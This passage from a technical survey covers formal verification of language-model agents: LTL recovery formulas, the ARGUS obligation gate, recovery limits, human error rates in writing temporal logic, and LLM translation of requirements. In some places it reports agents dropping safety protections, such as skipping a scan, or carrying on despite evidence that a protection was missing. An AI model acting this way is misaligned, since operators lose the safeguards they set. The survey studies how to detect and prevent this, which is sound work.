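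$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{failure}\rightarrow(\mathit{safe}\;\mathbf{U}\;(\mathit{safe}\wedge\mathit{ok}))\big)$$

Even this formula does not rule out agents that skip the protection before any failure, as GPT-4.1 mini did. To rule them out, the designer can require both G safe and G(failure → F ok).

"Safe" also needs careful grounding. For uploads, it could be "upload → scanned", where "scanned" means that a successful scan covers the file's current contents. If the agent edits the file after the scan, "scanned" has to become false again.

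### Carrying obligations into a new plan

ARGUS, the framework that Ma and colleagues propose, attaches obligations to effects instead of to the steps of a plan.

1. The operator writes a contract that lists the conditions for each kind of effect. An upload needs a scan and an authorization, whichever tool performs it.
2. ARGUS stores evidence together with what it applies to, such as the file's contents and the destination. If the scan fails after the authorization has succeeded, the authorization remains valid and the scan remains outstanding.
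3. The agent can submit a new plan, which ARGUS tries out in isolation, using copies of the files where the task involves files. It rejects the plan if any step has an outstanding obligation.
4. Immediately before each real effect, ARGUS checks the obligations again, because the file or the authorization may have changed.

A scripted test of the last step used 112 operations whose authorization was no longer valid. A version that rechecked authorization rejected all of them, while a version without the recheck rejected none.

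In a separate experiment with 864 runs, agents without a defence lost protection 97 times, while agents under ARGUS never did in 576 scheduled runs. Ma and colleagues point out that a correct gate should produce this result. The completion figures are more interesting because they compare two versions of the gate. One only blocked actions, and the other also gave the agent instructions for satisfying the missing obligation. The agent had the same tools under both. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, while DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The other two models gained little, one of them because it already completed nearly everything.

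This experiment changed only the response to a blocked action, so it is close to the one needed to settle the dispute over the "verifier tax". It supports the view that feedback explains part of the disagreement, though its tasks differ from Sah's.

ARGUS checks its obligations at run time, and Ma and colleagues neither state nor prove a temporal formula. The ARGUS gate enforces the kind of condition that "safe" expresses. They measure how often agents then recover, but nothing guarantees that an agent will recover.

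### Choosing where to resume

A repair also needs a starting point. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved document and then an experimental edit, which fails a check. When a later tool call fails, starting over repeats the approved work, while restoring the newest save brings back the failed edit. They want the system to decide explicitly which saved state it may use and what it may do from there. It can retry, roll back, resume or replan, or it can halt or escalate instead of continuing automatically.

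Sometimes the system has no acceptable way to continue. If the failed call may already have changed something outside the system, such as by sending a payment, a retry could repeat that change, even though version A of the document is still fine. Zhang and Liu therefore test cases where the system must stop, along with cases where it must continue so that a system that always stops doesn't look perfect.

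One of their implementations allows three recovery attempts and limits the number of steps and saved artifacts. It keeps its record of attempts outside the state that a rollback restores. Any counter that enforces a limit must also be kept outside that state, because if a rollback restored the counter, the agent could repeat the same failed repair forever, as in model A.

The experiments used constructed cases, most of them scripted:

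- In 20 pairs of runs with documents written by a language model, a system that restored the newest save chose a forbidden version every time, and one that followed the rules never did. All 40 final documents passed their checks, because the model repaired the forbidden versions afterwards.
- When the failure came at the eighth step, starting over cost eight extra actions and restoring the last save cost one.
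- In 36 runs that tested permission at the moment of failure, the system continued in all 12 that required it and stopped in all 24 that required that.

As Zhang and Liu acknowledge, these perfect scores show that the implementations follow the rules they were given. The scores do not measure how often real agents resume from a bad state. The experiments used no temporal formula, but their design suggests G(resume → permitted), a safety property whose violations may not be visible in the final document.

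### Three levels of recovery and a limit on attempts

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a fixed order for recovery actions. It is a position paper, with no implementation or experiments. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that those built as a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. In Wei's design, a plan is a fixed graph of steps, and a failed step goes through three levels of recovery.

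| Level | Intended for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local retry | Network errors, timeouts | Nothing: the same step runs again |
| Local patch | Invalid output, authorization errors | The configuration of the failed step |
| Replan | A missing dependency, an invalid plan | The whole plan |

The agent may not skip a level. The software records what has been tried for each failed step. It rejects a patch until there has been a retry, and rejects a replan until every failed step has had a patch.

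To get a maximum number of attempts, the designer has to choose limits for all three levels. Suppose these are two retries per configuration, one patch per plan and two replans. Each configuration then runs at most 3 times, each plan has at most 2 configurations of the step, and there are at most 3 plans, so the step runs at most 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 times. With b retries, p patches and r replans, the maximum is

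$$(1+b)(1+p)(1+r)$$

This assumes that a patch renews the retry budget and that the step appears in every plan. If the patched step gets only one run, the maximum falls to 4 per plan, or 12 in total.

Wei sketches a proof that, for one fixed plan with time limits and retry budgets, every step eventually reaches a terminal state. In LTL this is F(executed ∨ failed ∨ cancelled ∨ skipped) for each step. The sketch allows at most six state changes per step, but a step that succeeds on its first retry already makes seven. This is easy to fix because the retry budget is finite. The sketch also doesn't cover the case where a step needs several predecessors and one of them has failed. The scheduler has to cancel or skip such a step, or the step will wait forever.

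### What a limit guarantees

With a limit on attempts, model A no longer contains the run on which every repair fails, so it doesn't need a fairness assumption. The resulting guarantee depends on what happens after the last failed attempt.

| After the last attempt | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The agent stops in a permanent "failed" state | AG AF(ok ∨ failed) |
| A person takes over | AG AF(ok ∨ handed over) |
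| A fallback restores service every time | AG AF ok |

Only the last row guarantees recovery, and it requires evidence that the fallback works. Wei's theorem guarantees termination, which corresponds to the first row, since "failed" counts as a terminal state.

Model A satisfies AG EF ok, but adding a "failed" state with no transitions out makes that formula false. A limit on repair without a hand-over can therefore replace an endless repair with a permanent outage.

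Raising the limit helps only if the attempts have a real chance of success. If each of 18 attempts succeeds independently with probability 0.1, all of them fail about 15% of the time, but if the agent has the wrong password, all 18 are certain to fail. This is the best argument for Wei's levels, because a patch or a new plan changes what the agent does, while a fairness assumption is only a premise that repetition will eventually work.

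The strict order is harder to defend. An agent with the wrong password must try it again before correcting it, which wastes little. But an agent that must retry a payment that may already have gone through could charge the customer twice. Wei proposes tighter retry budgets for actions with serious side effects. Zhang and Liu's test rules, which forbid any automatic continuation while such an effect is unresolved, seem safer.

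### How fast recovery comes and how long it lasts

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) specifies both a maximum recovery time and a minimum time for which the recovered state must last. Without the minimum, an agent that restored service for one step and then failed again would count as recovered. The agents are devices in a decentralized wireless network, not language models. After a disturbance, all agents must learn the new condition of their environment within one time limit and then act optimally within another, and each result must last for a set period. Fast recovery makes lasting recovery harder, because an agent that revises its beliefs quickly has less evidence and is more likely to have to revise them again.

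For a single proposition "ok", with α as the maximum recovery time and β as the minimum duration, the pair becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{failure}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,\alpha]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\mathit{ok}\big)$$

After every failure, within α steps, a stretch of at least β consecutive ok points must begin. Alshammari and Bennis use a stricter pattern, which here would replace the part after the arrow with

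$$(\neg\mathit{ok})\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\;(\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\mathit{ok})$$

This also requires "ok" to be false until the lasting recovery begins, which rules out earlier recoveries that don't last. The table shows the values of both versions at the point of failure, with α = 4 and β = 3.

| Is the system ok at points 0 to 6? | Ok within 4 steps | Version with F | Version with U |
|---|---|---|---|
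| no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | true | true | true |
| no, no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes | true | true | false |
| no, no, yes, yes, no, no, no | true | false | false |
| no, no, no, no, no, yes, yes | false | false | false |

The third run meets the plain deadline although service lasts only two points. The second run has a false start at point 2. Whether a false start should count as a violation depends on the use. It does harm if the agent tells customers that service is back, but it hardly matters for an overnight backup. Seven points are always enough to decide both versions, so a monitor can detect a violation.

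A new disturbance can arrive before the required period is over. Alshammari and Bennis say that the gap between disturbances must exceed the time allowed for recovery plus the time the results must last. If agents have 2 steps to learn of a change and 2 more to adapt, and both results must last 3 steps, the gap must be more than 7 steps. Agents need this gap only if they use all the time allowed. Those that recover faster can satisfy the formulas with shorter gaps, although Alshammari and Bennis call the condition necessary.

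For a language-model agent, the designer should add G safe, or the agent could meet both time limits by dropping a protection. Ma and colleagues recorded whether tasks finished with their protections intact, but not how long a repaired system kept working, so their results can't show whether the duration requirement was met.

Alshammari and Bennis write out their temporal formulas. They report proving that the formulas are sound with respect to the time bounds and can be checked over a finite horizon, and they report that their method outperformed the baselines in simulations. They assume that at least one agent detects each change within a fixed number of steps and that messages arrive reliably within one step. They also treat learning of a change and adapting to it as separate requirements, which is useful for language-model agents too, given the 68 runs in which agents had correct evidence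 that a protection was missing and carried on anyway.

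## Studies of people and language models translating requirements into formulas

Whether a false start counts as a failed recovery depends on what the person who wants the guarantee means, and that person usually writes in English. For example, people can agree with every word of the requirement "After an outage the agent must restore service, and must not change customer data until a person approves" and still want different formulas.

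### One sentence, sixteen formulas

Suppose "outage" is true when an outage begins, "restored" when service returns, "change" when the agent changes customer data, and "approved" when a person approves. A reasonable translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{outage}\rightarrow(\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{restored}\wedge(\neg\mathit{change}\;\mathbf{W}\;\mathit{approved}))\big)$$

W ("weak until") is short for the pattern in the corrected refund rule: p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p, so approval need never come if the agent never changes any data. Three other readings also fit the English, and three short runs are enough to tell all four apart. After the listed events, nothing further happens on any of these runs:

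- Run 1: outage, restored.
- Run 2: outage, approved, change, restored, outage, change, restored.
- Run 3: outage, restored, change.

| Reading | What differs from the formula above | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | nothing | true | false | false |
| Approval must come | U replaces W | false | false | false |
| Only the first outage counts | ¬outage W (outage ∧ …) replaces G(outage → …) | true | true | false |
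| The ban ends when service returns | "approved ∨ restored" replaces "approved" | true | false | true |

On run 1, the agent restores service without changing customer data. The version with U is still false because nobody ever gives approval. On run 2, the agent changes data after a second outage without a new approval. On run 3, the agent waits until service is back and then changes data without asking. Some people would call that a clear breach, while others would say the rule applied only to emergencies.

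None of the four formulas sets a deadline for restoring service. Combining the choice of whether to set one with the other three choices gives 2⁴ = 16 formulas, not counting different interpretations of the propositions.

Those decisions can also change whether a formula accepts a run. If "approved" stays true once a person has approved, the basic formula accepts run 2, because the first approval covers the second outage. "Customer data" is also unclear. Adding a note to a support ticket might count as changing it, and so might restoring a database from a backup, which overwrites recent records. If restoring the backup counts as a change and is the only way to repair the service, the agent can't restore service without approval. Meeting the first half of the sentence then depends on a person, although that half mentions only the agent.

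### A formula that holds because its trigger never fires

All sixteen formulas hold vacuously on any run where "outage" is never true. Suppose the monitoring software sets "outage" only when every server is down, and the model of the system contains only partial failures. A model checker will then report that the requirement holds, even if the agent deletes customer records during every partial failure.

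A simple test for this is to replace everything after the arrow with "false", which gives G(outage → false), and run the check again. If the formula still holds, the first result did not depend on what the agent does after an outage. Checking EF outage gives the same information, since it tests whether the model can reach an outage.

Leaving out the G at the front has a similar effect. The formula outage → (F restored ∧ …) applies only to an outage at the first point of a run. If the system starts in normal operation, the formula is true whatever happens later.

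### How often people get LTL wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that a missing G was also the most common mistake people made when writing LTL. The project began after two of the researchers attended a robot planning talk where the speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

A first round with 90 students yielded productive questions. In three later rounds, people translated short formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. The sentences described simple devices, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

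| Group | People | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when describing LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had used or studied LTL before, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods. In each round, every English sentence had at least one translation that was missing a G. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 also misread U, taking p U q to be true even if q never becomes true. The first two rows of the table of readings differ on this point. Some people assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change. In a formula about approvals, the same assumption would make a single approval permanent.

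In the 2021 student round, 18 of the formulas counted as wrong were correct under a reading the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. The error rates therefore reflect some ambiguity in the English as well as misunderstanding of the logic.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching software built around mistakes that produce plausible formulas. In a talk about it, Prasad and colleagues use the sentence "The blue light turns on exactly once". The correct translation is ¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue). A tempting but wrong translation is F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which requires the light to be on at some point and off ever after. This formula does not constrain earlier points, so the light may flash ten times before the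 last one.

A later project surveyed more groups and added LTL on finite traces. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, report these error rates:

| Group | People | Writing formulas | Describing formulas | Matching formulas with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
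| Symposium on finite-trace logics | 24 | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| US students, textbook only | 31 | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| The same US course, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The first three groups answered many questions for both infinite and finite runs, while the US students answered only for infinite ones. The question sets differed in other ways too, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. The symposium's attendees included leading researchers, but the talk that introduced the survey didn't explain finite-trace semantics. The survey's opening questions served as a short primer, and ten of the 24 people finished within the 15 minutes set aside. Teaching helps. On an earlier homework about ordinary LTL, 92% of the 2023 UK students' answers were correct. The most useful result is that people in every group made the most mistakes when writing formulas and the fewest when judging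 a single trace.

### Reviewing a specification is hard too

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a study of 62 people that came close to testing whether a careful reviewer will catch errors in formulas. The study used signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the temporal operators and applies them to measured quantities such as position or speed.

Each participant saw 30 starting positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. The blue team had to avoid the red players, which is a safety requirement, and bring a flag home, which is a liveness requirement. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid (every plan satisfying it would win), whether some plan satisfying it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

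Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

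People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but there were only 13 of them, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred specifications written out in English to raw formulas or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The experiment used an unfamiliar game and offered small rewards, so the 45% figure is not an estimate of how well an engineer would review a familiar system. But an engineer who approves a specification after imagining one good run would make the same mistake.

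Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable or transparent. None of the research teams had tested this claim by asking people outside the team to interpret the specifications.

There seems to be no comparable study of people reading μ-calculus formulas. The only evidence is remarks by specialists, such as the story of experts puzzling for an hour or two over one line. Spronck and colleagues call such formulas "often hard to interpret" and cite this as a reason for including detailed correctness proofs. Judging by these remarks, readers would probably do worse with μ-calculus than with LTL, but nobody has measured by how much.

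### What it means for a machine's translation to be correct

Language models now write many of these formulas, and two tools from 2023 show the early approaches. In nl2spec, a language model links fragments of the English sentence to parts of the formula, and the user can correct the links. NL2LTL matches the sentence to one of a fixed set of formula templates. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists NL2LTL among studies with a moderate risk of bias, because these studies use hand-picked benchmarks in few domains and nobody has replicated them independently.

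Reports of accuracy are hard to compare because "correct" can mean at least four things.

| Standard | Test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | A parser accepts the formula | The formula can mean anything |
| Match with a reference | The formula has the same text as an expert's | Correct formulas with different wording fail |
| Logical equivalence | The formula is true on the same runs as the expert's | The expert may have chosen another reading or made a mistake |
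| Match with intent | The formula is true on exactly the runs that the requester accepts | Only the requester can judge, and may be unsure |

For example, G(outage → F restored) and ¬F(outage ∧ ¬F restored) are written differently but are equivalent, and an algorithm can prove it. The versions of the outage rule with U and W aren't equivalent, so a benchmark whose reference uses W would mark U as an error even if the requester wanted approval to be compulsory. The reference formulas may also contain errors, since experienced researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong in the 2022 study.

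*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cites as evidence a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL were semantically correct. PDDL describes a planning problem by its initial facts, available actions and goal. The lower number appears to come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Max Zuo and colleagues, where it is the result for GPT-4o, now an old model. These results show that syntactically valid output can often be wrong, but they don't measure the error rate for temporal logic. A PDDL problem involves long lists of facts, while the hard part of the outage rule is its few temporal operators.

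### Checking plans through a generated model

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a whole chain of translation and checking gave the right verdict. A language model received a planning problem and a proposed plan in English. It wrote a transition system in the input language of the model checker NuSMV and an LTL formula for the goal, and NuSMV then decided whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the language model also judged the plans directly.

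| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95 |
| GPT-5 | Model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30 |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of plans judged valid that were valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that the method recognized. GPT-5's score of 96.30 with the formal method is good, but GPT-5 did better without it and took about a third of the time. The accuracy of 95.89% excludes plans for which NuSMV could give no verdict, and it falls to about 89% if those count as failures.

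These results provide little evidence about temporal translation, because the formula had the simple form F goal and most of the work was describing the facts and actions correctly. Ramani and colleagues also found that several generated models passed the check without fully capturing the intent of the plan. The score therefore doesn't show whether a correct verdict on a valid plan came from a correct model.

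Unlike a direct judgement, the formal route produces a model and a formula that people can inspect, which is an advantage if the inspection works. But the same language model writes both, so if it overlooks a precondition of an action, the model checker has no independent information that would reveal the omission.

### What a 0% violation rate covers

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) addresses a narrower problem. Its system, AutoSafeLTL, turns an English task description into an LTL formula φ that must comply with a given list of safety rules, meaning that every run satisfying φ also satisfies every rule. An algorithm can check this compliance completely.

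The system has a language model draft the formula, then replaces the formula's atomic propositions with the most similar ones from the safety rules. An algorithm converts the formula and the rules into Büchi automata and searches for a run that satisfies the formula but breaks a rule. If it finds one, a language model explains the violation, the first model revises the formula, and the check starts again. Li and colleagues report a 0% violation rate against the given rules.

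The check suits its purpose because it covers every run, but it doesn't show that the formula still describes the task. A contradiction such as G ok ∧ F ¬ok passes every such check because no run satisfies it, which leaves no run that could break a rule. A formula that tells the agent to do nothing would often pass too. The system needs a separate test that some run satisfies the formula and completes the task.

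Replacing propositions with similar ones is also risky. In the traffic example, changing "go_straight_500m" to "straight_500m" is harmless. But in a customer-service system, the same step might replace "refund requested" with "refund issued", and the check would then prove a statement about the wrong event.

Li and colleagues assume that the safety rules are correct. Their printed example of a rule is

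$$\mathbf{G}\big((s\vee r)\rightarrow(r\rightarrow s\rightarrow l)\big)\rightarrow\mathbf{G}(k\wedge d)$$

where s means "straight for 500 m", r "right turn", l "left turn", k "straight for 1 km" and d "arrive at destination". It seems to be meant as a sequence of manoeuvres, but it contains no X, F or U, so s, r and l all refer to the same moment. With the usual grouping of chained arrows, the part before the last arrow holds for any car that never turns right and drives straight at the same moment. The rule then requires that car to be at its destination at every point, including the start. A formula can have a 0% violation rate against this rule and still be useless for driving.

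### Patterns as a way to avoid blank pages

One remedy is to give people ready-made formulas. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, collects recurring requirements and provides formulas for them in several logics. A user chooses a pattern, such as response ("this event always leads to that one") or precedence ("this event must come before that one"), and then one of five scopes: the whole run, or the part before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another.

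In the outage rule, restoring service is a response pattern, and requiring approval before a data change is a precedence pattern. Precedence doesn't require that approval ever come, so it uses W rather than U. The ban on unapproved changes continues after service returns if the rule applies "after an outage", but ends at that point if it applies "between an outage and the return of service". A person can choose the pattern and the period it covers without reading a formula.

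The researchers also tested how much the patterns cover. They asked for examples in spring 1998 and gathered others from the literature, according to the property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*. Of more than 600 specifications, over 94% were instances of the patterns. The catalogue therefore covers most of what users of verification tools were already writing, but this doesn't show that a newcomer can pick the right pattern for an English sentence, and later requirements for language-model agents may be different.

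Patterns also let users avoid writing μ-calculus formulas by hand. The templates of Spronck and colleagues cover all the liveness patterns in the catalogue, so a user can supply the actions and a fairness assumption instead of composing nested fixed points. The user still has to understand the fairness assumption, which is often the hardest thing to choose.

### Reading the formula back in English

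Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that the requester can compare it with the original sentence. In AutoSafeLTL's drafting stage, a language model translates the first formula into English and then writes a second formula from that translation.

Back-translation can catch a swapped proposition or a missing condition, but it works badly when the English is ambiguous. Both ¬change U approved and ¬change W approved naturally become "no change until approval", so the requester sees the original words and accepts either formula. A useful back-translation has to state the formula's consequences, for example "If nobody ever approves, the agent has broken this rule."

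In the human studies, people had lower error rates when describing formulas than when writing them, which suggests that turning logic into English is easier than the reverse. But in the capture-the-flag experiment, English versions of the specifications didn't make people significantly better at spotting the bad ones. Spotting a bad specification requires working out everything it allows, which is harder than reading a correct English version of it.

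### Checking requirements against each other

Consistency checks need no judgement from the requester. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) develops a way to check whether any behaviour satisfies all the requirements written in that logic together. If none does, at least one requirement is wrong. The paper also warns that language models make mistakes when translating requirements and need careful human supervision.

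Most mistakes leave the requirements satisfiable, so a satisfiability check misses them. All the readings of the outage rule pass, since each is true on a run without outages. The conflicting formulas for sub-tasks in the framework by Allegrini and colleagues would also pass, because they can all be true on a run where no sub-task fails. To find that conflict, the designer has to add a requirement that a sub-task fails and rerun the check. For the outage rule, the added requirement is F outage.

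Even then, satisfiability only requires one run in which the environment cooperates. Suppose the agent must restore service within three steps and every repair changes customer data. The requirements are consistent because a person might approve the repair at once. But synthesis would show that the agent can't guarantee them, because the person might take a day.

### Asking about runs instead of formulas

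In the surveys, people were best at judging individual traces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method for finding the right formula by asking questions about traces.

Their learner starts with a few traces that the user has marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with those labels and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis. It then searches for a trace on which the hypothesis and another formula from the list disagree. The user's label for that trace eliminates at least one of the two formulas and often many others. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other formula without asking the user.

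In the worked example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. The target formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}(\neg\mathit{pickup}\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathit{deliver})\big)$$

At one stage the hypothesis requires only that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. The learner shows the user a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which refutes the hypothesis, and the learner replaces it with the target. The whole process took 16 labels, including two at the start.

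The user can also answer questions such as "Is something required missing?" and then state part of the requirement in English. The robot example took 16 labels with such a hint about deliveries and 20 without it. The learner can first compare the formulas that fit the hint, so a wrong hint only wastes some questions. Or it can exclude the formulas that don't fit, but then a wrong hint may exclude the right formula.

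When the learner compared all rivals, it identified all 36 target formulas in the experiments, choosing from up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial traces, this took on average 6.2 more labels for unrestricted traces and 2.5 for traces from a known environment. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%.

A program played the user in all these experiments. Some runs included wrong hints, but the program labelled every trace correctly. One wrong label from a real person would permanently eliminate the intended formula. Roy and Huang also assume that something else has already translated the hints correctly, and they set the maximum formula size just above the target's size. The targets had at most three propositions and seven symbols, counting a negated proposition as one symbol. The basic outage rule has four propositions and, when W is written out in full, twelve symbols.

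Even so, this seems the most promising remedy for the errors that the human studies found. A distinguishing trace shows the disputed case to a reviewer who would otherwise stop after imagining one good run. By judging the three runs in the table of readings, a requester would show which of the four formulas they want without seeing any logic. The method doesn't require a complete search, because a language model could propose several translations and an algorithm could look for runs that distinguish them.

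Clarifying questions in plain English take even less effort, but someone must first notice that there is a choice. A translator that reads "until" as U without considering W has no reason to ask whether approval must eventually come. Comparing formulas finds such differences mechanically, but only among the candidate translations it is given, so it needs at least two.

### Disagreements and words without a test

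Suppose two managers see run 3, where the agent changes data after restoring service, and only one accepts it. Neither has misunderstood LTL, and a better translator wouldn't help, because the organization hasn't decided what its rule is. Byron Cook counts reaching agreement on such rules among the main difficulties in Amazon's work. A distinguishing run still helps, because it turns a vague argument about wording into a decision about one case. Recording the other manager's objection as an error by the language model would be a mistake.

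Other difficulties come from deciding whether a proposition is true. For the rule that an agent must never harm a customer, the temporal part is G ¬harm, which even a novice would probably get right. But nobody can write a short program that reads a tool call and reliably decides whether "harm" is true, since the same kind of update to a customer's record might correct a spelling mistake or remove an allergy warning.

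A trace can also reveal this problem. If a user looks at a run containing "change" and answers that it depends on the change, the vocabulary is missing a proposition. Adding "deletes medical information" would let a formula distinguish the two updates. Repeating this gives a list of testable events that covers part of what people mean by harm. The formula forbids only those events, and its name should reflect that. Calling the proposition "harm" would suggest a broader guarantee than the check supports.

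Another option is to have a language model judge whether an action is harmful and use its answer as the proposition. This covers cases that nobody listed, but G ¬harm then means only that the judge never classified an action as harmful. A model checker can't determine how often the judge is wrong, so that has to be measured separately. Rules such as "no data deletion without approval" are better kept as separate formulas with their own tests, so that a mistaken judgement about harm doesn't weaken them.
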